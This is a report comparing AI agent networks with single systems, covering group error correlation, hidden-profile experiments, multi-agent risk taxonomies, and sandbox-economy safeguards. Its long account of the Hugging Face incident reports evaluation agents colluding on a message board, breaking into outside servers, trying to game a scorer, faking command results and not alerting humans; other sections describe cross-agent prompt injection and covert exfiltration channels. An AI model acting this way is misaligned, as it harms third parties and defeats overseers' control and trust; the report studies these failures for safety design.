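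Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that organisation matters too. The best predictor of the factor was whether the abler agents had more connections, followed by the agents' average ability. One group that included the strongest of the eight models cost 75% more than a group with a much weaker model in its place, but scored lower, at 98.8 against 108.4 on a scale like that of IQ, because of how the agents were connected. The first predictor is a correlation between the agents' ability and their number of connections. It is undefined when all the agents are equally able, so the result is little help in designing a group of copies.

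A short battery of tests could therefore help to rank designs for a network. But it can't show that a network is general, because generality depends on the weakest domain and the factor mostly reflects average performance. Among Zhou and colleagues' groups, scores for games and writing correlated at only 0.09, so a group's score on one barely predicted its score on the other.

### Why different estimates help

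When a group averages numerical estimates, its members' errors partly cancel. The exact relation is

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

Each member's error equals the difference between the member's estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives the identity, because the members' differences from their average sum to zero, which removes the cross term.

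Suppose a company's true revenue is 100 and three agents estimate 90, 120 and 105. Their squared errors are 100, 400 and 25, which average 175. The average estimate is 105, and the estimates differ from it by 15, 15 and 0, so their variance is (225 + 225 + 0)/3 = 150. The squared error of the average estimate is 25, which equals the average squared error minus the variance (175 − 150).

The group's average can never do worse than its members do on average, because a variance is never negative. It can do worse than the best member, and here it equals the agent that said 105. More variety helps only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average squared error. If the first agent says 60 instead of 90, both rise by 500, the variance from 150 to 650 and the average squared error from 175 to 675, so the group's average is as far from the truth as before.

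Three copies of one model might estimate 118, 120 and 122 because they all make the same mistake about what counts as revenue. The estimates have an average squared error of about 403 and a variance of about 3, so averaging them removes less than 1% of the squared error.

### How shared errors limit a vote

Shared errors weaken votes in a similar way. Suppose that five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

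10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are perfectly correlated, their majority answer is also right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Now suppose the agents all give the same answer on a fraction ρ of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority is then right with probability 0.70ρ + 0.837(1 − ρ), which is about 75% when ρ = 0.6. The majority of five independent agents that are each right only 65% of the time would do slightly better, at 76%.

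An operator can estimate ρ, the correlation between agents' errors, before paying for more agents. If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on 9% of questions. If they are both wrong on about 22%, ρ is about 0.6.

Copies of one base model can give different answers to the same question because models choose their words partly at random, but the copies tend to do badly on the same questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which again averages 70%. A vote of five copies is right on 99% of the easy questions and 1% of the hard ones, or about 75% overall. More copies won't raise this, because voting makes the group more likely to give the model's usual answer, even when that answer is wrong.

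The results of Choi, Zhu and Li, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages them, fit this picture. Given how accurate single runs were, five independent voters should have reached about 80%, but the actual vote reached only about 75%. (The comparison is rough, because it applies one formula to an average over several models and benchmarks.)

A checker that recognises right answers raises the group's maximum accuracy, because only one member then needs to be right. According to *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), when identical agents all see the whole task, adding agents can't raise accuracy above the chance that at least one of them is right. For the five copies above, that chance is 85%.

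### Groups whose members hold different evidence

Tran and Kiela, in arguing for a single agent, assume that it can see all the evidence. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, an experiment in which no member of a group sees all the evidence. Each member receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong choice, and a few private facts, which point to the right one when the group combines them. The members don't know which facts are private. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that these groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

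This can happen even if nobody is being secretive. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability 0.3 (an invented value), a fact known to all four members of a group comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time. The chance that four facts, each known to a different member, all come up is below 1%. In a group of eight, a fact known to everyone comes up 94% of the time, while a fact known to one member still comes up 30% of the time.

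Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the experiment for language models. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter ready. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out West City and East Town and leave North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

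| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |

GPT-4.1 agents did better than people when given all the information, but worse when they had to combine it through discussion. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between performance with partial and full information for people, and 31% for the agents. The agents could use a private fact once someone shared it, but they rarely considered what others might know but hadn't mentioned. Different prompts and longer discussions didn't remove the problem, and larger groups did worse. A simple structured protocol for sharing information helped substantially.

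These scores don't predict how agents would do on ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which agents nearly always succeeded with all the facts and nearly always failed without all of them. A group whose shared facts support the correct answer would do much better.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's preprint on PACE also includes a hidden-profile experiment with an open-weight model. Agents that each held part of the evidence and debated did better than a pool of independent agents with a smaller budget. But they did worse than agents that received irrelevant messages from another task, and worse than random guessing among the four options. Debate may have made the agents more confident in the option that their shared facts wrongly favoured.

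### What carries over to agents

Like people, agents tend not to share facts that only they know, at least for the models tested so far. This is easier to fix in agents, because they can exchange far more text than people can say or remember in a meeting. Suppose the bank's Agent B has read that a large customer is bankrupt, and Agent C has found a footnote showing that this customer provides 40% of a company's revenue. Neither fact is alarming alone, but Agent A will see both if every agent has to list what it has found before anyone makes a recommendation.

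The benefit of equal turn-taking in human groups may not carry over to agent groups. Woolley and colleagues found that groups of people did worse when a few members dominated the conversation. But Zhou and colleagues' best centralised agent groups usually had the strongest model at the centre, and they also beat groups in which every agent could read all the others. An operator can measure each agent's ability beforehand, while people in a meeting often have to guess who knows best.

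Social sensitivity is harder to judge because Zhou and colleagues did not measure an equivalent ability in their agents. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that the ability to infer other people's mental states predicts group performance equally well online and face to face, so the link doesn't depend on seeing faces. Li and colleagues' results suggest this ability would be worth measuring in agents, since their agents failed mainly at working out what others might know.

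Some findings about human groups apply only partly to agent groups. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from language models with 341 from human teams. Human and AI teams both had more creative ideas when their conversations ranged widely, but only the human teams also benefited from smooth conversation.

An operator of AI agents can fill a team with copies of its best member, which a manager can't do with people. This makes the team more able, but also makes its members' errors more correlated. Copying also permits cleaner experiments. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) treats collaboration as an ability of a single model and measures it while holding the rest of the team fixed. Researchers can't do this with people, because people remember the last attempt.

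A firm that owns all the agents can often avoid the hidden-profile problem by giving a single agent every file. In Li and colleagues' tests, that raised accuracy from 30.1% to 80.7%. An open network whose members keep their records private can't do this. It has the most to gain from combining what its members know, but the agents tested so far combine information badly unless somebody imposes a protocol.

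## Comparing the risks of a network with those of a single system

A network that gets better at combining what its members know also gets better at causing harm. Tomašev and colleagues think that such a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, but they also warn that agents can collude, or fail to coordinate, in ways that nobody could predict by studying them individually. A network may therefore be safer than a single system in one respect and more dangerous in another.

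### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. For example, the bank's Agents B and C might each rely on the other to check whether a filing is up to date, so that neither does. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two holiday assistants bid up the price of a room beyond what either client wanted to pay. Aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent this if the users want incompatible things. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high.

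Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another needs
- network effects, where a small change to one agent or connection alters how the whole group behaves
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours agents with undesirable traits
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops
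- problems of commitment and trust, where agents can't make believable promises and so miss deals that would help them all
- emergent agency, where harmless parts combine into something with new goals or abilities
- multi-agent security, which covers the new attacks and weaknesses that groups bring.

A patchwork AGI would be a case of emergent agency. The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim to have found all of them. They call for new tests of how likely and how severe the risks are.

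### Safe agents in an unsafe network

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, warns of agents that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Suppose the bank wants to be sure that no web page can trick its agents into sending client records to a stranger. Its agents have these permissions:

| | Reads web pages | Opens client records | Sends messages outside the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
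| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Agent D | No | No | Yes |

A tester plants a malicious instruction on a web page and tests each agent alone. Agent B reads the instruction and obeys it, but it has no records and no way to send them. Agents C and D never see the page. All three pass the test. When the bank connects them, B forwards the instruction to C as an ordinary request from another agent, C supplies the records, and D sends them out.

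Testing the agents in pairs would not reveal the problem either, because every pair lacks one of the three permissions. A network of 20 agents has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A single agent with all three permissions would have failed the original test.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that single-agent safety tests cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. That is a little too strong for this example, because someone with the table of permissions and a map of the connections could have found the leak on paper. But the owner of Agent B might have neither if other firms owned Agents C and D.

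### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents causing harm together is from July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, using at least tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work alone and without internet access. To pass, an agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

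Some of the stuck agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

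The message board began with one agent's request for help, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. An agent with a large remaining budget took over the first agent's notes and began to assign work. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (METR's notation for a partly redacted name) and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from it, sometimes indirectly. Agents named an "owner" for shared resources and posted HOLD or VETO to stop others from acting. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

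The agents often coordinated poorly. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do this. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer.

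METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's record might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. Two thirds of the agents also expressed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or infrastructure for shared use. Often they had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

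In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the main model involved was an unreleased internal one. Most of the agents were therefore copies of one strong model. They divided the work into what they called lanes by assigning roles, not because their skills differed. The incident is evidence that strong agents can organise themselves without an appointed orchestrator, but not that specialists can together become general.

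METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it did not compare the group with a single agent on an equal budget, and was unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied. Their habit of collaborating probably came from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this training to improvised channels.

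### Visibility of reasoning

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network changes the problem from aligning an opaque mind to regulating external interactions. When Agent A requests a revenue figure from Agent C, the bank can log the request. Inside a single model, the same step is a pattern of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

But each agent in a network is itself a model, and is just as opaque inside as a single system. A developer can monitor the reasoning steps that a single model writes out, much as they can monitor the messages between agents. Those messages may also be misleading. *The AI risk repository* raises the possibility of steganography, in which models hide messages inside innocent-looking text.

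The Hugging Face incident offers some support to both sides. The agents wrote their messages and reasoning in more or less readable English and often stated their motives openly. But many messages were so compressed that an outsider would struggle to follow them, though other agents seemed to understand them at once. METR used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI to analyse around 1,300 transcripts and the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their commands, though only in small tests. OpenAI says its system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not been running it on these evaluations.

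### Ability to stop the system

An overseer can halt one agent in a network and leave the rest running. This is less disruptive than shutting down a single system that does everything, so overseers may be more willing to do it. But stopping an agent doesn't stop the work it has handed to others. Tomašev and colleagues say that the ability to interrupt a network depends on tracking every delegated task, and in an open network many of those tasks run on someone else's computers.

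OpenAI had already erased one message board in early July, when it rebuilt the service that the agents were misusing. Testing resumed on 7 July and the agents had a new board the next day. The agent that founded the new board passed its notes to a successor, which continued its work.

On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time, and METR could not establish why. They included all eleven that an AI classifier had picked out as the most important coordinators of the attack, and activity on the board fell sharply. Losing the coordinators may have slowed the group, but other agents turned to OpenAI's own systems and kept breaking into them until 19 July. OpenAI then began to shut down the test runs, which it could do because it owned them all.

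### Concentration of power

A single AGI would give great power to whoever controlled it, or to the system itself if nobody did. A network with many owners spreads that power, and members can refuse to cooperate. However, Tomašev and colleagues fear that one group of agents could outcompete the others and use its resources to resist correction. They also worry that powerful people, or the network itself, could take control of the central bodies needed to enforce the network's rules. At Hugging Face, no agent kept control for long. PHASEONE[big] sent about 20% of assignments at first and about 5% later, as other coordinators emerged.

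People could also lose power without anyone taking it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with one another until they need nothing from outside their group. Competition drives them all to produce more, and replacing one company changes little, because the replacement faces the same pressure. Critics can reasonably ask when a company that serves its shareholders would start to act against them. The scenario works only if competition punishes companies that hold back and shareholders can't agree to restrain them all.

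*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. If AI replaces these, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power. A single company's model could pose the same danger, since it could replace just as many workers. A network might make the danger harder to notice, because each replacement would be a separate, sensible decision by a different owner. So far, the evidence for both accounts comes from arguments and historical comparisons, not observations of AI networks.

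### Speed of change

A developer can release a far more capable model to millions of users in a day, but can test it first. A network usually grows more slowly, but it may change while in use, for instance when somebody installs a better orchestrator.

A running group can also change very fast. Early on 11 July, one agent found a flaw in Hugging Face's systems and another posted a working method to the board. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack, but by the afternoon more than 90% had joined. None of them needed new training to join, so tests of the model before and after that day would have given the same results.

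### Accountability

In a network, each handover can leave a record of which agent did what, while the steps inside a single model are hard to separate. With a nearly complete set of transcripts, METR could trace virtually any message to its author. Responsibility for the attack is harder to assign, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. One agent suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials, another found them, a third reproduced the method for reading private files, and a fourth gained the ability to run code.

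OpenAI ran all the agents, so it was at least clear which company was responsible. If four firms had owned them, each might have said that its agent only passed on information.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) distinguishes failures in how agents interact from failures in how people govern them, and this incident involved both. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

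### Correlated failure and collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that people can safely use powerful AI systems they don't fully trust by having the systems check one another. Collusion succeeds only if every system that could expose it stays silent. Designers can make collusion unlikely by training the systems differently, giving them different jobs and information, limiting their communication, and rewarding any system that reports another's mistake.

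Suppose a harmful plan has to get past five checkers, each with a 20% chance of letting it through. If they decide independently, the chance that all five let it through is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 20%, the same as for one checker.

Hardly any of Drexler's conditions held in the Hugging Face incident, so the incident doesn't refute him. Most of the agents were copies, they communicated freely, and nobody had offered a reward for reporting misconduct. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because the email would have amounted to deceiving someone outside the test. Still, the incident suggests that copies can't be relied on to expose one another.

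Hundreds of the agents also made the same mistake. They had all read in one paper that the scorer would check their transcripts, and they worked for days to get around this check, although it didn't exist.

Correlated failure can do damage even when nobody colludes. In an invented example, ten trading agents each sell their shares once the price has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. If all ten are copies that sell after a 2% fall, a 2% fall becomes 7%. If their limits are 2%, 3%, 4% and so on, only the first agent sells and the fall stops at 2.5%. If the limits are half a point apart, each sale triggers the next and the fall reaches 7% again, so small differences between agents may not help. Testing any one agent alone would show it adding at most half a point to the fall.

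A designer who chooses copies to reduce conflict between agents accepts a greater risk of collusion and shared mistakes.

### Exposure to attack

An attacker who takes over a single general system gains all of its capabilities. Taking over the bank's Agent C gives the attacker access only to records, provided that the other agents don't trust it too readily. But a network has more places to attack. If each of 50 agents independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The network is safer only if the damage from one compromised agent stays contained.

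The Hugging Face agents trusted each other too readily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because doing so was outside its task. When another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

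### The effects of ownership and a shared model

Most of these comparisons depend on who owns the agents, on whether they share a base model, or on both.

| | Effect of having many owners | Effect of sharing a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Each owner sees only its own agents' reasoning | Copies may understand terse messages that outsiders can't |
| Stopping | Nobody can halt every agent | Withdrawing a faulty model stops all the work at once |
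| Power | No owner controls the whole | The model's developer influences every agent |
| Speed | Upgrades arrive at different times | One update changes every agent |
| Accountability | Responsibility is disputed | Little effect, unless the model itself is at fault |
| Correlated failure | Little protection if the owners buy the same model | Agents make the same mistakes and collude more easily |
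| Exposure to attack | An attacker may be able to add its own agents | An attack that works on one agent probably works on all |

A group of copies under one owner, like the one at OpenAI, is close to a single system for most of these purposes. An owner who notices a problem can inspect the group and shut it down. An owner who runs several different models keeps that control and gains checkers that are less likely to fail together, but still holds all the power. When many owners run different models, power is spread more widely, but nobody can see or stop the whole network.

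The least safe arrangement is a network in which many owners' agents all run on the same model. No owner can inspect or halt the whole network, and the agents may fail together. This arrangement could easily arise without anyone choosing it, if hundreds of firms separately rent the cheapest general model that does their work.

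## Setting the boundary between an agent economy and the outside world

When many firms own the agents in a network, no firm can make the network safe by improving its own agents. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that safety will also depend on the environment that the agents share. Tomašev and colleagues want to design that environment. They would have agents trade inside a bounded digital market with four layers of safeguards:

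- Market design sets the rules of trade, including what may enter and leave the market.
- Baseline safety sets the standards that each agent must meet before it can join.
- Monitoring looks for failures that the rules didn't prevent.
- Regulation adds liability, insurance and international agreements from outside the market.

This is defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can hold when another fails.

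A Russian news report of 1 December 2026, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, describes a three-part plan of detection, containment and accountability. It credits five Google DeepMind scientists, including Tomašev and Simon Osindero, but doesn't name their publication. *Distributional AGI Safety* has five authors, including those two, and its May 2026 version already contains nearly all of these measures, so the report has probably just grouped the same plan differently. But the report also says the scientists admit that agents' identifiers can be forged and that monitoring every interaction may cost too much. The May version calls for "unforgeable" identifiers and doesn't discuss that cost, so a newer text may exist. The three-part version also leaves out the safety standards for individual agents, which are a whole layer of the original.

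### Whether the layers fail independently

Tomašev and colleagues claim that the layers would be robust enough together if their failures were "largely uncorrelated". Suppose that each layer misses 10% of dangerous events. If the layers fail independently, all four miss 0.1⁴ of these events, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a chance c that a common cause defeats every layer at once, and let m be each layer's miss rate the rest of the time. All four layers then miss

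c + (1 − c)m⁴

of dangerous events. With c = 5% and m = 10%, this is about 5%, or 500 times as many. A fifth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

Testing the layers one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. If each layer misses 10% of events, and half of those misses have a cause common to all four layers, the individual test results look the same as before, but the four layers together still miss about 5% of events.

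A single fault could defeat several of the plan's safeguards at once. The monitors read logs that the market produces, and investigators and courts would rely on the same logs. A ledger that nobody can alter also preserves false entries, so an agent that records something false could mislead three layers at once. An agent's reputation, permissions and link to its legal owner all depend on its cryptographic identity, so a thief who steals the key gets past all of these. If the agents and the programs that check them share a base model, a flaw in that model could affect both.

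An operator can look for common causes of failure across the layers by staging attacks on the whole system and counting those that get past every layer. To test the legal layer, investigators would have to show that they could identify the responsible owner. If 59 attacks all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such attacks would succeed. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would succeed, at the same confidence level, takes about 30,000 failed attacks. Neither estimate is much use if real attackers try something different.

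### How agent economies differ

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade a sandbox economy. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them and by their permeability, which is how freely events inside can affect the outside world and the reverse. The examples here are invented:

| | Closed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
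| Designed | A laboratory market that uses play money | A bank's market that buys data from approved suppliers |
| Spontaneous | Agents that swap credits nobody else accepts | Personal assistants that shop and pay on the open web |

"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that an agent economy will form spontaneously and be permeable to the human economy unless people act to prevent it. A fully permeable agent economy is just AI agents taking part in the human economy, and calling it a "sandbox" is useful mainly as a reminder that it could be more closed off. A completely closed economy would be useless outside research, because nothing its agents produced could reach anyone.

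No single firm sets the permeability of the whole economy. Suppose ten banks can each earn an extra $1 million a year by letting their agents make outside payments, and each bank that does so adds $200,000 a year to every bank's expected losses from a crisis. Each bank gains $800,000 by opening a payment channel, whatever the others do. If all ten open one, each earns an extra $1 million but expects to lose $2 million. They would all do better with the channels closed, but that requires an agreement or a regulator.

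### Options for each channel

Tomašev and colleagues recommend a permeable sandbox in which the designers define, monitor and gate every channel. The middle column below describes this option.

| Channel | Closed | Gated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in | Stored copies of documents | Approved sources, through a gateway | The whole web |
| Code out | Runs only on an isolated machine | Released after tests and review | Runs directly on live systems |
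| Payments | Play money | Separate currency with limited conversion | Ordinary money |
| Messages | None leave the economy | Fixed forms, to approved recipients | Free text, to anyone |
| Human approval | For every outside action | For risky actions and a random sample | None |

Incoming data can carry malicious instructions, so a gateway has to clean what it lets in. It also has to limit what agents send out when they ask for data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that agents with permission only to read the web used an obscure German wiki to exchange some 18,000 posts. Even a request to read a web page can send text out, because the address can contain it. An agent that makes 1,000 requests an hour and can choose 100 characters in each address can send out 100,000 characters an hour. Giving agents stored copies of web pages prevents this because the requests never leave the economy,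 but the copies go out of date.

Agents' code needs review before it runs, since afterwards it may be too late. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so a reviewer who checked only its outside actions would have seen nothing wrong.

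For payments, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a special currency that would partly insulate ordinary money from agents' rapid trading. They have in mind the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading apparently set off a sudden market collapse. Suppose a fault credits one agent with a million units, each worth a dollar. A bank that converts at most $10,000 a day and checks its accounts every evening loses at most $10,000 before someone notices. The limit could make a panic worse, though, because agents that doubt they will get their money out have a reason to convert before others do. The limit also achieves little unless someone stops agents from buying outside services directly with the currency.

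Fixed forms limit how much an outgoing message can reveal. A form with three fields and ten choices in each allows 1,000 different messages. A 16-digit account number has 10¹⁶ possible values, so leaking one takes at least six forms, whereas an agent that writes free text can leak it in one sentence. The drawback is that agents can't use fixed forms to negotiate an unusual contract, because its terms won't be among the listed choices.

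The economy may also need gates between its own markets. Tomašev and colleagues propose putting agents with different powers in separate sub-markets and sending requests between them through a slow, monitored gateway. In the earlier example of leaked client records, the bank could then have checked Agent C's request to Agent D without checking everything either agent did.

### Why human approval fails at high volume

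Suppose the bank's agents take 100,000 outside actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check about 200 a day, so the bank would need 500 reviewers. Each would see a harmful action about once every 50 working days, and few people stay alert when nearly everything they review is harmless.

The bank could instead have a program choose the riskiest 1% of actions for review. Five reviewers could then handle the work, and if the program picks out 80% of the harmful actions, each reviewer would see one or two a day, which makes it easier to stay alert. But if the reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they see, the system stops only 72% of all harmful actions, and about three a day still get through.

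These figures apply only if the agents don't adapt. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm its reviewers or manipulate them. For example, an agent could split a $50,000 payment into fifty payments of $1,000 to stay under an approval limit, so the limit should apply to the day's total. An agent could also flood the review queue, so actions should wait when the queue is full, even though this tempts managers to raise the limits. Reviewers should see the actual payment or code rather than the agent's description of it.

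People can also approve rules instead of individual actions. A manager might let Agent B buy filings from five named suppliers for up to $2,000 a month, and an ordinary program could enforce the rule. This works well for routine purchases, but it doesn't help with new kinds of action, which need human judgement most.

### Safety against usefulness

An agent economy is valuable because it can affect the outside world, and it can do harm through the same channels. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. The risk of opening a channel depends on which others are open. Closing any one of the three channels involved in the bank's leak would have prevented it.

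Suppose web access is worth $300,000 a year to the bank, access to records $400,000, and free-text messages $200,000, and a leak would cost $50 million. Fixed forms are worth half as much as free-text messages but make a leak much less likely.

| Channels open | Value | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web and records | $700,000 | 0 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Web, records and fixed forms | $800,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $750,000 |
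| Web, records and free text | $900,000 | 2% | $1,000,000 | −$100,000 |

The gated channel is the best option here, but only if the chance of a leak with fixed forms is below 0.2%. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability for a new kind of network. It therefore makes sense to start with narrow, well-defined uses, as Tomašev and colleagues advise, because the possible loss is then small even if the estimate is badly wrong.

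### Choosing permeability by sector

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect the choice to vary by sector, with high-risk sectors perhaps requiring closed trials first. They don't say how to rank the sectors. A regulator could ask whether people can undo the harm, how fast it spreads, and whether it falls on people who never agreed to deal with the agents. Those questions might lead to starting points like these:

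| Activity | Starting point | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booking holidays | Permeable, with a spending limit | Losses are small and people can cancel many bookings |
| Updating software | Gated, with a gradual release | Firms can restore the old version, but a fault may reach many users first |
| Trading shares | Closed trial, then very small trades | Losses can spread within seconds |
| Running a power grid | Closed trial, then advice to human operators | A blackout can kill people who have no connection to the market |

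The rule should depend on what an agent does rather than on its owner's industry. A bank's report-writing agents need much less insulation than the agents that trade its shares. The rule should still apply when one agent delegates to another. Otherwise a trading agent could get around its limits by asking a lightly regulated shopping agent to make the purchase.

Permeability also depends on the economy's size. If agents handle 1% of a country's share trading, an error in their market may hardly matter outside it. At 40%, the same gates might no longer protect outsiders, because the prices everyone else traded at would depend on what the agents did. A regulator would have to review the boundary as the economy grew, even if nobody had changed it.

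### What each agent must show before it enters

Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to resist attacks, stop when told to, stay within its own sandbox and be aligned with what people want. They also want records of its decisions that an auditor can follow.

Robust agents withstand malicious inputs and sudden changes in their environment. The bank can test Agent C by hiding instructions in filings and counting how often it obeys. The pass mark should depend on how permeable the economy is. If C obeys 0.1% of hidden instructions, an attacker who can show it only ten has about a 1% chance of success. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63%. A certificate earned in a closed market is therefore weak evidence of safety on the open web. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to renew their certificates as tests improve. Agents should also renew them after any change of model, instructions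 or tools, since a new tool can make a harmless agent dangerous.

Interruptibility means that authorised overseers can safely stop an agent and any work it has handed to others. A tester might halt Agent A halfway through a report and check that Agents C and D stop too. The agent also has to restart safely after a false alarm. For instance, each payment can have a unique number so that the agent doesn't pay twice after a restart.

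For containment, each agent works in a local sandbox and deals with the market only after passing local checks. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that containment can be completely strict for an individual agent. They are more hopeful about systems such as CaMeL, in which a separate program controls where data may go. Even if the model fails to recognise an attack and obeys a malicious instruction, it can't send data somewhere forbidden. In the bank's case, client records could carry a label that allows them to go only to the bank's own staff. Agent D then couldn't send them out, even if B and C had both been fooled, provided that the label stayed with the records at each handover.

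Alignment is the hardest requirement to test. Current training mostly teaches models to behave well towards people, and Tomašev and colleagues expect it to need changes for dealings between agents. A tester could have another agent offer C a better rating if it inflates a revenue figure. A refusal would be some evidence of alignment, but C may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

Meeting one requirement may make another harder to meet. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI thinks training its agent to resist malicious prompts may have led to the agent's email scripts. If so, training for robustness caused an alignment failure. An agent should therefore retake all the tests after such training, not just the robustness test.

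### From closed trials to open markets

Most of this plan doesn't exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures still need development, and according to the December news report, so does the infrastructure for identifying and auditing agents. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google.org announced up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. According to the blog sensemaker, the funders asked for sandboxes and testbeds, studies of agent networks, and better systems for identity and reputation. Funding this research isn't evidence that any of these safeguards work. The same month, Montti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* a Google DeepMind scientist's view that any system of web agents will naturally fail at scale.

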